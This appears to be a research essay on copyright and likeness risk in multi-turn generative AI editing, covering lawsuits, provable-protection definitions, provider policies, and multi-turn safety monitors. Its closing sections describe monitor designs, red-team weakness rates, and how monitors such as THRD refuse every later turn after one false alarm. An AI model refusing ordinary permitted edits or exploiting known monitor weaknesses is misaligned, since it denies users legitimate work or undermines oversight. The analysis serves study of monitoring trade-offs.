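It also makes the training data as important as the user's history, and outsiders seldom know what the data contains. Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. and other studios are suing the image generator Midjourney and will now be able to examine its training data. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin approved an agreement between the parties. Midjourney must identify every place where it stores the images and videos used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model and its video model. It must then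 copy all the images and videos, with their captions and other associated data, into cloud storage that the studios' outside lawyers and experts control. It must also supply an inventory and a sworn declaration, from a named person whom the studios can question, that it has left nothing out.

For those models, experts should be able to look up whether the system had access to a particular film still. Ordinary users can't, because only the studios' lawyers and experts can search the data.

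Owners may not need that much evidence to start a case. Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno, Inc* describes a separate suit by independent musicians, in which Suno argued that the musicians had to point to outputs resembling their own songs. The court disagreed and let the claim proceed, because the musicians had given about 100 examples of outputs that copied or closely resembled other people's songs and had alleged that Suno designed its model to mirror the songs it trained on. They still have to prove the claim.

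### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, tried to turn access into something measurable. For each copyrighted work C, they imagine a "safe" model that a developer has trained without C. They call the real model k-near access-free if, for every work C, every prompt x and every possible output y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe_C(y | x)

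Here p(y | x) is the real model's probability of producing y in response to x, and safe_C(y | x) is the safe model's. The number k, measured in bits, limits how much access to C can raise the probability of any output. If k is 1 and the safe model has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing something substantially similar to C, the real model's chance is at most two in a billion.

Vyas and colleagues also give a way to build such a model. They split the training data in two, so that each copyrighted work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. The combined model gives every output the lower of the two models' probabilities, rescaled so that the total is 1. If the first model has memorised a picture that the second was not trained on, the combined model uses the second model's tiny probability for that picture and almost never produces it.

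One experiment tested a related method on a small image generator whose training data included many added copies of two pictures. The method rejected any output whose probability under the full model was too far above its probability under the two half-models. It rejected about 3.5% of the outputs, and none of the 2,000 remaining pictures copied either of the two.

The guarantee covers one output at a time, and allows each to be up to 2ᵏ times as likely with the real model as with the safe one. Since each turn in a trajectory may build on the last, these factors multiply, and after n turns a given series of outputs can be up to 2ⁿᵏ times as likely. With k = 1 and twenty turns, that is 2²⁰, or about a million, so the guarantee would allow a risk of one in a billion to grow to about one in a thousand. The actual risk could be far lower, but the guarantee no longer rules out one that high.

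Cohen proves that a model can satisfy the definition for any k, however small, and still let a user recover all of its training data word for word over many prompts. In his construction, each prompt asks about one bit of the data, and the model answers at random with a slight bias towards the correct value. With k = 0.1, it can answer correctly 53.6% of the time. One answer reveals almost nothing, but about a thousand let the user identify the bit with 99% certainty.

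His other counterexample needs only one prompt. It uses a model that looks up works by their unprotected ideas, so a user who asks for advice in rhyme about setting out in life and facing fear and loneliness could get the whole of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* Splitting the training data between two models doesn't prevent this. The model trained on the book gives every other text a probability of zero, so when the method takes the lower of the two models' probabilities for each text and rescales the results, the book is the only possible output. This doesn't contradict Vyas and colleagues' theorem, because the k that their method achieves varies with the prompt and becomes very large for this one.

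Cohen designed both models to break the definition, and he accepts that the method may still be useful in practice. In a more realistic experiment, Li, Shen and Kawaguchi used protected image models to generate many pictures from the same prompt and kept whichever was closest to a target picture. This raised the chance of an infringing picture from 0.40% for a single attempt to 13.64% when the prompt was the target's original caption, and from 8.52% to 77.36% when the prompt was optimised for the purpose. Their version of the protection differed from the original, so Cohen treats the result as strong evidence of weakness but not proof.

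Near access-freeness also faces a legal objection. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that people who copied a plaintiff's work can't defend themselves by showing that another source would have given them the same result. Cohen agrees. If a near access-free model produces a close copy, its user can't escape liability by arguing that a safe model might have done the same. The definition is useful only to the extent that it makes close copies rare.

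### Cohen's clean-room test

Cohen's alternative covers the whole interaction, including any number of prompts and anything the user already knows. It compares the real world with an imaginary clean room, where the same user works with a model trained on the same data minus C and everything derived from it.

A user is "β-blameless" if, in the clean room, they have at most a β probability of producing something substantially similar to C or to another copyrighted work outside the training data. A training method is "(κ, β)-clean" if every β-blameless user has at most a κ probability of copying in the real world. This means the developer promises that people who wouldn't have copied without the model's exposure to a work are unlikely to copy because of it.

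This test distinguishes two kinds of convergence that look the same in the output. Cohen would protect a user who asks for an Italian plumber and gets Mario, because that user would probably have got an ordinary plumber in the clean room, so the resemblance came from the model. Cohen would not protect a user who has Mario in mind and spends forty turns choosing the closest picture, because that user's choices provide the information needed to reach Mario and could well do so in the clean room too.

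He proves that one kind of training meets the definition. Differential privacy limits how much any single training item can affect the finished model, with a parameter ε that is smaller when the limit is stricter. If no copyrighted work has contributed to more than one item, then approximately

κ = e^ε · N · β

where N is the number of copyrighted works to which the data gives access. Cohen's example has ε = 5 and N = 200,000. Someone writing a wedding toast, who could tolerate a 10% risk of copying, would then need a β of about three in a billion. (Cohen gives one in a million, which doesn't fit his formula.) He guesses that a conscientious user could achieve between one in a million and one in a billion, so even the wedding toast is near the limit.

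The data requirement is even harder. Cohen thinks that people could check tens of thousands of items for shared copyrighted material, at considerable expense, but calls it hopeless for the data behind a large general model. No one, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen believes that people can be blameless mainly because they avoid copying every day despite constant exposure to other people's work.

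A provider couldn't simply replay an editing log in a clean room. In Cohen's mathematics, the user is a procedure that one can run twice, but a real user's log may contain "the second one", referring to a picture that the clean-room model would never have drawn. Replaying only the opening request is more practical. If a model without the character turns that request into something generic, that is at least some evidence of where the resemblance came from.

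### What an editing log can prove

A log of the user's requests and the system's outputs is the nearest thing most users will have to the Bee Gees' tape. Suppose that a designer spends thirty turns on a mascot for a plumbing company, and the result looks like Mario. Nintendo's lawyers and the designer's could draw opposite conclusions from the same entries:

| Entry in the log | Evidence of aiming at Mario | Evidence of honest design |
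|---|---|---|
| She begins with her own sketch | The sketch may already copy him | She chose the main features before the model added anything |
| She writes "less like Mario" | She knew the character | She was trying to move away from him |
| She picks "the second one" repeatedly | Each pick brought the mascot closer | She never mentioned a target |
| She goes back to an earlier version | The later one had drifted away from him | She was exploring and changed her mind |

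The request to make the mascot less like Mario is the most awkward entry. A careful designer should write it, but it also proves access, and the Japanese guidance would count her as a user who knew the work. If the final picture is still too close, her caution is no defence to infringement. It should help her show that she didn't infringe wilfully, and in the United States wilfulness affects how much a court can award.

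The rejected pictures may be better evidence than the words. If the designer chose at random among four pictures each time, she would pick the one closest to Mario five times in a row about once in 1,000 attempts (4⁵ = 1,024), and twenty times in a row about once in a trillion. A long run of such picks is therefore unlikely to be chance. But it doesn't prove that she was thinking of Mario, because someone who simply likes round noses and big moustaches would make many of the same choices. She might also have remembered him unconsciously, as in Harrison's case. The calculation requires the provider to keep the rejected pictures as well as the chosen ones, which somewhat reduces privacy.

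Users can also write a misleading log, for example by describing Mario as "the client's grandfather" and giving an innocent reason for every edit. An honest log is most persuasive when the work couldn't have been in the model's training data, for example because the artist made it after the developer had finished collecting that data. If the system also had no web search and the user uploaded nothing, the log and the dates together make a strong case for independent creation. Mario is so famous that the user has almost certainly seen him and the training data almost certainly included him, so the log can provide some evidence of purpose but very little about access.

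### Whether repeated prompting makes the user an author

Users may also want the same log to claim copyright in what they have made, since American law requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court refused protection for a picture because the applicant had named a machine as its only author. The court didn't have to decide how much a person using such a machine must contribute.

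The US Copyright Office gives repeated prompting little weight. In a January 2025 report, it concluded that prompts alone don't give users enough control over the result with the technology then available, and it compared revising a prompt to rolling the dice again. It had already refused to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a prize-winning picture for which Jason Allen said he had entered at least 624 prompts into Midjourney. Allen challenged the refusal in federal court in Colorado in 2024. But the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, whose maker had repeatedly selected parts of a picture and had the software redraw them. That registration covers his selection and arrangement of the generated parts.

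In *Skater Beagle and the Puzzle of AI Creativity*, the law professor Matthew Sag is more generous to users who work in stages. He explains that when a short prompt produces a detailed picture of a beagle on a skateboard, the model fills in details nobody decided, such as how the ears fly and how steep the hill is, from patterns in its training data. Sag finds it hard to imagine a single prompt making someone an author, but he thinks working back and forth with a system often will, as long as the user does more than pick a favorite from "a beauty pageant of AI creations".

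The Japanese guidance is similar. Repeatedly checking the result and revising the instructions may count towards authorship, but a large number of attempts doesn't in itself, and neither does merely choosing among outputs. Chinese courts have been more willing to recognise users as authors. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court protected a picture whose maker had chosen and adjusted the prompts and settings. In 2025 the same court rejected a claim from someone who had no original record of making a picture and offered a later reconstruction of the process.

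The more the log proves that the user decided on the nose, the moustache and the cap, the stronger the user's claim to authorship, but the harder it is to argue that the model introduced the resemblance to Mario by itself. A user who only kept picking the second picture can more easily blame the model, but has a weak claim to own the result. Authorship wouldn't excuse infringement, and under section 103(a) of the US Copyright Act, a new work gets no protection for any part that unlawfully uses someone else's copyrighted material.

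## What providers answer for and what their own rules say

Copyright owners usually sue the company that runs the generator rather than the person who typed the prompts. The company has more money and can change what the system makes for everyone. A provider's legal risk from a user's thirty edits therefore depends partly on whom a court regards as the maker of the finished picture.

If the provider made an infringing copy, it is a direct infringer even if it didn't know the copy was infringing. If the user made the copy, the provider may still be liable. Contributory liability depends on whether the provider intended people to use its service for infringement. Vicarious liability depends on whether the provider could supervise the infringement and had a direct financial interest in it.

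### Who makes the output

American courts generally hold someone directly liable only for "volitional conduct", which roughly means doing the copying rather than just owning the machine. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a cable company let customers record programmes on its central computers, and a federal appeals court held that the customer who pressed the button made the recording. Suno uses the same logic when it argues that a prompt is the user's act.

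But a user who asks for an Italian plumber and gets Mario has chosen much less of the result than the cable customer, who got exactly the programme they chose. Robert Rosenberg, an entertainment lawyer, contrasts Midjourney with video hosting in Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025): "YouTube didn't create the work. Midjourney created the work."

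The Munich Regional Court took a similar view in November 2025, when it ruled for GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, in a case about the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT had reproduced much of the lyrics when prompted. OpenAI argued that its users were responsible for the outputs. The court held OpenAI responsible because the prompts were simple and because OpenAI had chosen the training data, built the models and run them. The decision was open to appeal.

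The Munich court's reasoning about simple prompts would be harder to apply to a long editing session, because someone who spends forty turns choosing the face closest to a particular actor has supplied much of the information in the result. The company would still have chosen the training data and built the model, so a court following Munich might hold both the user and the company responsible. The session log would be the best evidence of how much each contributed.

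Midjourney and the film studios suing it have already fought over access to such evidence. According to *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026), the court refused in June to make the studios hand over prompts that hadn't generated the images in their complaint. Those prompts could have shown whether one ordinary request was enough to get a character or whether the studios' testers had to steer the system towards it. Without them, Midjourney will find it harder to argue that the images resulted mainly from the testers' steering.

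American judges have so far let claims about outputs go ahead. In October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss authors' claims that ChatGPT's outputs infringe the copyright in their books. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reports that he relied on two outputs about novels by George R.R. Martin. Stein decided only that the complaint described a possible infringement, and didn't settle whether OpenAI or the user had made the outputs.

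Providers may also argue that an output is only a draft. Randall McCarthy, another lawyer whom Bloomberg Government interviewed, said it has "never been the law that you're guilty of infringement before you're done painting". That claim is too broad for a system that saves every version, since *Sega v. Accolade* established that intermediate copies can infringe too. McCarthy makes a stronger point when he says that a provider can't tell from an output what the user will do with it, which matters for fair use.

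### *Cox v. Sony*

The US Supreme Court sharply narrowed contributory liability in March 2026, in a case against Cox, an internet service provider with about 6 million subscribers. In roughly two years, Cox had received 163,148 notices linking its customers' connections to music piracy. It sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement. A jury had ordered it to pay the record companies $1 billion.

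In the Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing either that the provider induced infringement by actively encouraging it, or that the service was tailored to infringement, meaning that it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. A provider isn't liable merely because it knows that some customers infringe and does too little about it.

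Thomas illustrated the difference with two older cases. People could use Sony's Betamax video recorder to copy films illegally, but also to record television programmes and watch them later, so Sony wasn't liable for selling it. Grokster's file-sharing software had lawful uses too, but the company had promoted it as a tool for infringement, so it could be held liable.

Seven justices joined the opinion. Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that Cox should win, but only because the record companies couldn't prove the company intended to help infringers. Sotomayor objected that providers could now sell connections to known infringers "without lifting a finger to prevent infringement". She would have left room for other kinds of liability, such as aiding and abetting.

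In Cox, Thomas noted as background that internet providers know little about how people use their connections and can't directly control it. An image generator, by contrast, receives every prompt and makes every picture. But the rule covers "the provider of a service" and has no exception for providers that know more, so this difference will probably matter more for direct and vicarious liability.

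In 2025, Judge Stein let a contributory infringement claim against OpenAI proceed on the basis of "actual or constructive knowledge", meaning that the company knew or should have known of users' infringement. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim* (2025) warned that the Supreme Court might reject that standard. After the Court did, the New York Times dropped its contributory claim against OpenAI (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI*, 2026). In August, Stein also refused to let the newspaper add a new contributory claim against Microsoft.

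### MiniMax's advertisements and Midjourney's motion

The Chinese company MiniMax failed to get the contributory infringement claim against it dismissed, largely because of how it had advertised. It markets its image and video generator, Hailuo AI, as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax*, MiniMax promoted the service on social media with generated pictures of superheroes owned by the studios suing it, and paid Instagram users to do the same. The studios also allege that MiniMax kept offering the service after they sent it a letter documenting infringements.

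On 22 May 2026, Judge Stanley Blumenfeld refused to dismiss the studios' claims. He held that the targeted advertising was enough to allege inducement. He also let the direct claims proceed because sample pictures made by the studios' lawyers suggested that Hailuo readily produces infringing images when prompted. The studios say the pictures often included costumes, accessories and other details "beyond what was specified in the prompt". If they can prove that, MiniMax will find it hard to blame the user for everything in the picture.

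In July 2026 Midjourney asked for judgment on the contributory claim, arguing that a provider isn't liable merely because some users exploit its service. The studios responded in August that *Cox* still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Midjourney replied that the studios had shown no "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement, as summarised in MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026). In mid-October, PayAuthors listed the motion as still pending before Judge John Kronstadt.

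The outcome may depend on whether Midjourney did anything comparable to MiniMax's advertisements. Even if Midjourney wins, the studios can continue with their claim that Midjourney itself copies their characters, which doesn't require them to prove inducement.

The studios also argue that Midjourney could protect their characters with filters like those it already uses against adult content and gore. Midjourney says it can't police tens of millions of users and relies on copyright owners to notify it. Under *Cox*, failing to filter doesn't by itself make a provider contributorily liable, but it may still be evidence of intent alongside other facts. Sotomayor pointed out that the court in *Grokster* had counted the lack of filters against the company, together with its advertising and a business model that depended on heavy use.

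A provider can face a legal claim over a single tool even when the wider service has many lawful uses. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) describes a case in which authors accuse NVIDIA of giving customers scripts that download a dataset containing pirated books. NVIDIA argued that its AI development platform has many lawful uses. The judge considered the scripts separately and let the claim proceed because the scripts plausibly had no lawful use. By the same reasoning, a voice editor's many lawful uses might not protect its provider from a claim over a button labelled "match this celebrity".

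### Does watching the sequence increase the risk?

A provider's lawyers might worry that reviewing whole sequences of edits creates evidence against the provider. If software records that a voice has moved steadily closer to one actor's over fourteen turns, the provider can no longer claim that it didn't know.

For contributory copyright claims, *Cox* removes most of that worry. Knowledge alone doesn't create liability, and Thomas counted Cox's warnings and suspensions in its favour. A provider that detects convergence and warns the user should be at least as safe as one that never checks for it. But *Cox* gives providers little reason to start checking, because those that don't are safe too.

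Providers run a legal risk when they detect a problem and ignore it. Six days after *Cox*, a California judge let a photographer's claims against Twitter continue. Frankfurt Kurnit reports that the photographer had sent more than 100 takedown notices and that Twitter had allegedly done nothing. The judge distinguished the case from *Cox* because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with Thomas's statement that insufficient action isn't enough to make a provider liable, so other judges may not follow it. An owner's notice is also much stronger evidence of infringement than a provider's own similarity score.

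Direct infringement doesn't require knowledge, so a provider can't avoid liability by not checking its outputs, but knowledge can increase the damages. US law allows up to $30,000 for each infringed work, or $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For example, if a monitor flagged pictures of 100 different characters, the provider released them anyway, and a court found that all of them infringed, the maximum would be $3 million, or $15 million if the court also found wilfulness.

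*Cox* doesn't cover vicarious liability, because the Supreme Court declined to consider that part of the case. Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style LLC et al. v. Meta Platforms Inc. et al* (2026) describes a suit by Eminem's music publisher in which the court accepted that Meta's alleged power to "stop or limit" infringement met the supervision requirement. The claim failed because the publisher hadn't plausibly connected the infringement to Meta's income.

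A provider that can refuse any request probably already has the power to control what users make, so reviewing whole sequences of edits would add little to that power. The dispute would be about the provider's financial interest. Yelena Ambartsumian, a lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government, thinks Midjourney doesn't want to filter characters because users like them. If the studios could prove that people subscribe for the characters, they would have much better evidence of a financial interest than the publisher had against Meta.

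A provider's knowledge is most likely to add to its legal risk in cases about voices and faces, which *Cox* doesn't cover. If its monitor identifies the actor, the provider could have the knowledge that the California and Tennessee statutes require. But the documentary's producer would normally publish the narration, so the provider's main risk would come from voices it publishes itself, for instance in a public voice library.

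A provider could also keep the log for use in a lawsuit without having software judge every turn, though the log might help the rights owner instead.

The law punishes a provider more for ignoring what it finds than for looking. It also gives a provider more reason to check outputs than to review sequences of edits, because direct infringement concerns the copy itself. Most of the case for reviewing sequences must therefore rest on grounds other than copyright liability.

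### Anthropic's policy for a thousand users

Providers' own rules can go further than the law. Askell and colleagues recommend that Claude imagine a thousand users, including when a task has been split up, and so treat its decisions as "more like policies than individual choices".

Under this passage, Claude should judge the whole context, including earlier turns, but it need not refuse whenever a series of requests looks suspicious. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in a million would misuse them. It can help with others even if most of the people asking have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large.

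Imitating an actor's voice falls between these. It can take work from the actor and deceive listeners, but it doesn't kill anyone, and a court can often stop it. If one in twenty producers who make the same fourteen edits is trying to copy someone, refusing them all would interrupt nineteen people doing ordinary work for each imitator it stopped. Askell and colleagues treat such unhelpfulness as a real loss, and they say Claude should avoid assuming bad intent unnecessarily. They also want Claude not to help people violate intellectual property rights, so the one imitator matters too.

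They also generally hold Claude to a higher standard for things it does unasked than for things a user has requested, a distinction that suits convergence well. A model that adds a famous character's features to a plain description does so unasked, so it should arguably take more care to avoid the resemblance than if a user had tried to produce it. The user would also lose little if the features were removed.

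The passage on split tasks sets no threshold for how many harmless edits should arouse suspicion, or how close to a target they have to come. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgement to strict rules, and accept that this makes Claude's behaviour less predictable. A producer working on a deadline might prefer a cruder rule that she could read in advance.

### Consent to use a face or voice

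Other providers' rules for real people mostly depend on consent and on how someone will use the result. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibited using a person's realistic image or voice without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI forbade deceptively impersonating someone without disclosure. Both rules apply regardless of how many edits the user made, but they depend on how the output is used, which a provider often can't see when generating it.

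Some products ask for consent before generation begins. When OpenAI launched its Sora 2 video app in 2025, people could record themselves and decide who could put them in videos. ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices, required the speaker to read a text aloud before it made its most accurate kind of clone, so that software could compare the live voice with the uploaded recordings. In 2024 it also introduced "no-go voices", a safeguard to block clones of certain political candidates.

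These checks work when a user starts with a real person's face or recordings. They would not catch the documentary's producer, who uploads nothing and names nobody. If her narrator gradually comes to sound like the actor, neither she nor the system may notice the resemblance, so they would not know whom to ask for consent. A list of blocked voices would help only if it included the actor and the software checked each new version against it.

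OpenAI avoided this problem in its 2024 voice assistant by limiting the model to a few approved voices, which actors had recorded, and using a separate program to check whether its speech had strayed from the approved one. This is output-level review, but it requires only a recording of the approved voice, not one of every person who might object. The method suits an assistant with a fixed voice but wouldn't work in a tool for designing new voices, because its users want a voice that isn't on the list.

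According to OpenAI's safety document for its March 2025 image generator, the system could depict adult public figures, who could ask the company to block images of them. This policy allows satire and news illustration without permission, but it leaves the person depicted to object, and a moderately well-known actor may not learn of the option until the pictures have spread.

### Blocking a name or replacing it

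The same document described refusing attempts to generate a picture in the style of a living artist, though OpenAI still permitted broader studio styles. The rule is easiest to enforce when the user types the artist's name, but a user can build up the style through ordinary edits without ever typing it.

Midjourney was more permissive. In 2024 it introduced a style-reference tool that lets a user upload a picture and ask for a new one that looks similar, without naming an artist. A provider that offered such a tool but wanted to protect living artists would have to identify the artist from the uploaded picture or compare the result with the artist's work.

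Music generators often replace an artist's name instead of refusing the request, as Suno says its system does. When Google added its Lyria 3 music model to Gemini in February 2026, it said that Gemini would treat a named artist as broad inspiration for a track's style or mood, and that filters would check the output against existing content.

Replacing a name lets the user keep working, but it leaves an already specific description unchanged. In their suits against Suno and its competitor Udio, record companies relied on prompts that gave a song's decade, topic and genre and described the artist, and they allege that the resulting music strongly resembled their recordings, according to McKool Smith's *UMG Recordings v. Uncharted Labs (d/b/a Udio)*. Universal has since settled with Udio, so a court won't rule on the allegation in that part of the dispute.

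Name filters also catch legitimate uses of a name. A musician may want to use her own name, or may share one with somebody famous. A designer who writes "less like Mario" is trying to move away from him, but a simple filter matches only "Mario". If it deletes the name, the system loses the most useful part of the instruction. Prompt-writing software that recognised the negative could instead add Mario to the list of things to avoid, which has worked well in tests on image generators.

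Users may not know that the system has replaced part of their prompt. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be open when it declines part of a task, and they criticise giving someone a watered-down version without explaining why. By that standard, a music generator should tell the user that it has replaced the singer's name with "slow Chicago blues". Otherwise the user may mistake the change for an error and spend ten more turns adding details that bring the result closer to the singer.

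Replacing a request can also remove evidence from the record. If the provider saves only the rewritten version, the log contains a request for slow blues but no sign that the user wanted a particular singer. To review the sequence later, the provider would need both versions.

The rules differ most clearly in what they examine and in the cases that they leave unresolved:

| Rule | What it mainly judges | A case it leaves open |
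|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on split tasks (2026) | The whole context | How much weight a run of harmless edits should carry |
| OpenAI on likenesses (2025) | Consent and use | A private draft that resembles someone by accident |
| OpenAI on living artists (2025) | The request | A style reached through ordinary edits |
| Google on named musicians (2026) | The request, then the output | A described voice that matches no existing track |
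| ElevenLabs on accurate clones | The speaker's consent | A new voice designed without recordings |
| Midjourney on copyright (2025) | Material that an owner reports | A close copy that nobody reports |
| Suno on artists' names (2026) | The request | A detailed description without a name |

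## How software judges a whole conversation, and how often it errs

To judge whole conversations, a provider needs software that decides at every turn whether to act on what has happened so far. Most of the monitors researchers have built for this are meant to detect dangerous requests spread over several turns. Their results concern weapons, fraud, hate and similar content, so they don't show how well a monitor would detect a voice or picture coming to resemble a real person or a protected work.

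A monitor can interrupt a harmless session (a false alarm) or stay silent during a harmful one (a miss). *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) defines both over the whole sequence, so a single wrong alarm at any turn makes the session a false alarm. False alarms therefore become more likely as editing sessions get longer. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of turns, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 26% of harmless thirty-turn sessions. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of turns, it will interrupt 3%.

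### Reading the whole conversation

The simplest design is a classifier that reads everything so far and answers yes or no. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's earlier system used separate classifiers for the user's prompt and the model's response. The newer "exchange classifier" checks the response as the model writes it, along with the preceding conversation.

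Hired testers found 2 serious weaknesses in the new design in 226,000 attempts, about half the rate of the old one, which had 13 in 695,000, though two is a small number to base a rate on. The first version also cost 50% more to run, so Anthropic added a cheaper classifier that screens all traffic and passes only the suspicious 10% or so to the better one.

A later version flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial, down from 0.38% for the original system. Those flags include any real attacks, so it flagged at most about 0.05% of harmless traffic. This is the best figure for any of these monitors, but it comes from a narrow subject that hardly ever arises in ordinary use, whereas most users of an editing tool ask for small changes to voices and faces.

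The monitor that Leng and colleagues used on hateful picture stories is also a plain classifier, a general-purpose Gemini model that reads all the prompts so far. In a second test, the user supplied the first picture and the monitor read it along with the prompts. It caught 92.6% of 969 hateful stories and flagged none of 990 harmless ones. The lack of false alarms is more impressive because the harmless stories were close copies of the hateful ones with the hateful element removed. Even so, with a sample of 990, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 0.3%.

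Detection from the finished pictures alone was less reliable. The paper's best method, which described the pictures and then judged the description, had a detection rate of 80.2%, compared with 67.5% for the best existing detector. Specialised image-safety models did far worse. The best of them reached 34.9%, and Llama Guard 4 reached 1.4%.

In this test, the history contained more useful evidence than the output because the prompts spelled out the story, including the captions that made it hateful. A likeness monitor that read only prompts like "a little slower" would probably do badly, even if the same design works well on stories.

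### Setting the alarm threshold

Many classifiers give a probability instead of a yes or no, and the provider has to choose where to draw the line. Schirmer and colleagues test a simple method. After each turn, the classifier estimates the probability that the conversation is safe, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time this falls below a fixed threshold. To choose the threshold, the provider runs the monitor on n conversations that people have labelled safe and records the share R that it wrongly flags. It then picks the most sensitive threshold for which

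n/(n + 1) · R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the false-alarm rate that the provider will accept. The second term allows for the limited size of the sample. For a 1% limit, the provider needs at least 99 safe conversations, and with only 99 the threshold must produce no false alarms among them. With 999 it may produce nine.

The method kept false alarms within the limit on average. It performed about as well as more complicated statistical monitors and raised alarms earlier. But a threshold can't make up for a weak classifier. In conversations where people had tried to get harmful answers from a model, Llama Guard's detection rate levelled off below 80% as Schirmer and colleagues allowed more false alarms. The limit on false alarms is also guaranteed only if future sessions resemble the labelled ones. A provider that set its threshold using podcasters' sessions could get many more false alarms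 from professional impressionists.

### A running risk score

A running score carries suspicion forward from one turn to the next. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, use a language model in three roles. The first rates the current request from 1 (harmless) to 5 (dangerous). The second reads the conversation and decides whether it shows malicious intent, and the third decides whether the system's last response could help someone do harm. The score for the current turn is

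F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) · √(αH² + βE²)

Here R is the rating of the current request. H is zero if the second role found nothing wrong on the previous turn and a fixed positive number if it did, and E works the same way for the third role. α and β set how much H and E count. The factor in brackets gives history its full weight when R is 1, half its weight when R is 3 and none when R is 5. An obviously dangerous request is therefore judged on its own, while history counts most when the current request looks harmless, which suits a series of small edits.

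The system adds a penalty when the score rises over three turns. But the condition Ma and colleagues wrote also holds when the three scores are equal, so a producer whose every edit scored 1 would receive the penalty. A low final score leads to a normal answer, a medium score to an answer with safety constraints, and a high score to a refusal.

After one refusal, the system refuses every later turn in the conversation without checking it. Ma and colleagues defend this for settings where security comes first, since checking again would give an attacker more chances. In an editing tool, a false alarm at turn 5 would block every later edit in the session.

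### A sequential test for edits that move closer

Knowing how probable each step is makes a running score easier to interpret. The sequential probability ratio test, developed by the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s, compares two explanations as evidence arrives and stops once the evidence favours one strongly enough. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) gives the version for yes-or-no observations, which would suit a series of edits.

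This example and its numbers are invented. Suppose that software can tell whether each edit moved the narrator's voice closer to the actor's. A user who is targeting the actor moves closer with 75% of edits, and an innocent user does so with 50%. The score starts at zero:

- An edit that moves closer adds ln(0.75/0.50), or 0.405.
- An edit that moves away adds ln(0.25/0.50), or −0.693.

The provider accepts a false alarm in 1% of innocent sessions and a missed detection in 10% of targeting ones. The test then raises an alarm at ln(0.90/0.01) = ln 90, or about 4.5, and clears the user at ln(0.10/0.99), or about −2.3.

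Eleven edits in a row that move closer to the target bring the score to 4.46, just below the threshold, and the twelfth triggers the alarm. In the original narrator example, where every edit moved the voice closer, the alarm would come at a similarity of 0.68, two edits later than under the projection rule and three earlier than under the output check. With a more realistic targeting user, who moves away from the target in a quarter of edits, the test would take about 29 edits on average to reach a decision.

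The result depends heavily on how often innocent users' edits move closer to a protected voice or face. Generative models tend to drift toward famous examples, so an edit can move closer even when the user isn't trying to. If that raises the innocent rate from 50% to 65%, each closer edit adds only ln(0.75/0.65), or 0.143, to the score, and it takes 32 closer edits in a row to trigger the alarm. The average number of edits before the alarm catches a targeting user rises to about 165. An output check would have stopped the narrator at edit 15.

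If the provider doesn't know about the pull and leaves the innocent rate at 50%, an innocent user's score drifts upward by about 0.02 per edit. If sessions continued until the test reached a decision, it would flag nearly half of innocent users instead of 1%. The pull is probably stronger for some famous people than for others, so the provider would have to measure the innocent rate for each target.

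Measurement error also slows the test. If the software misjudges the direction of one edit in five, a targeting user appears to move closer 65% of the time instead of 75%, while an innocent user still appears to do so 50% of the time. Even if every edit appears to move closer, the alarm then takes 18 edits to trigger, and the average for a targeting user rises from 29 edits to about 84.

The test result also doesn't depend on how close the voice is to the actor's. Twelve small steps from a similarity of 0.05 to 0.17 would trigger the same alarm as twelve that ended at 0.68, although nobody would recognise the actor at 0.17. A sensible version would count steps only after the score passed some minimum.

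### Monitors that do more than refuse

A monitor can intervene without making the assistant refuse. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) presents TrajSafe, a small separate model that reads the conversation before the assistant answers each turn. It usually does nothing, but sometimes it adds a private instruction telling the assistant to ask about the user's purpose, limit the answer, steer toward a safer goal or refuse.

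Guo and colleagues trained the monitor TrajSafe with a reward based half on whether the conversation stayed harmless and half on restraint. With a harmless user, TrajSafe got the full restraint score of 1 only if it never intervened, and a single intervention in a ten-turn conversation cut the score to 0.27. With a malicious user, it got zero for never intervening, the full score for one or two interventions, and less for each further one.

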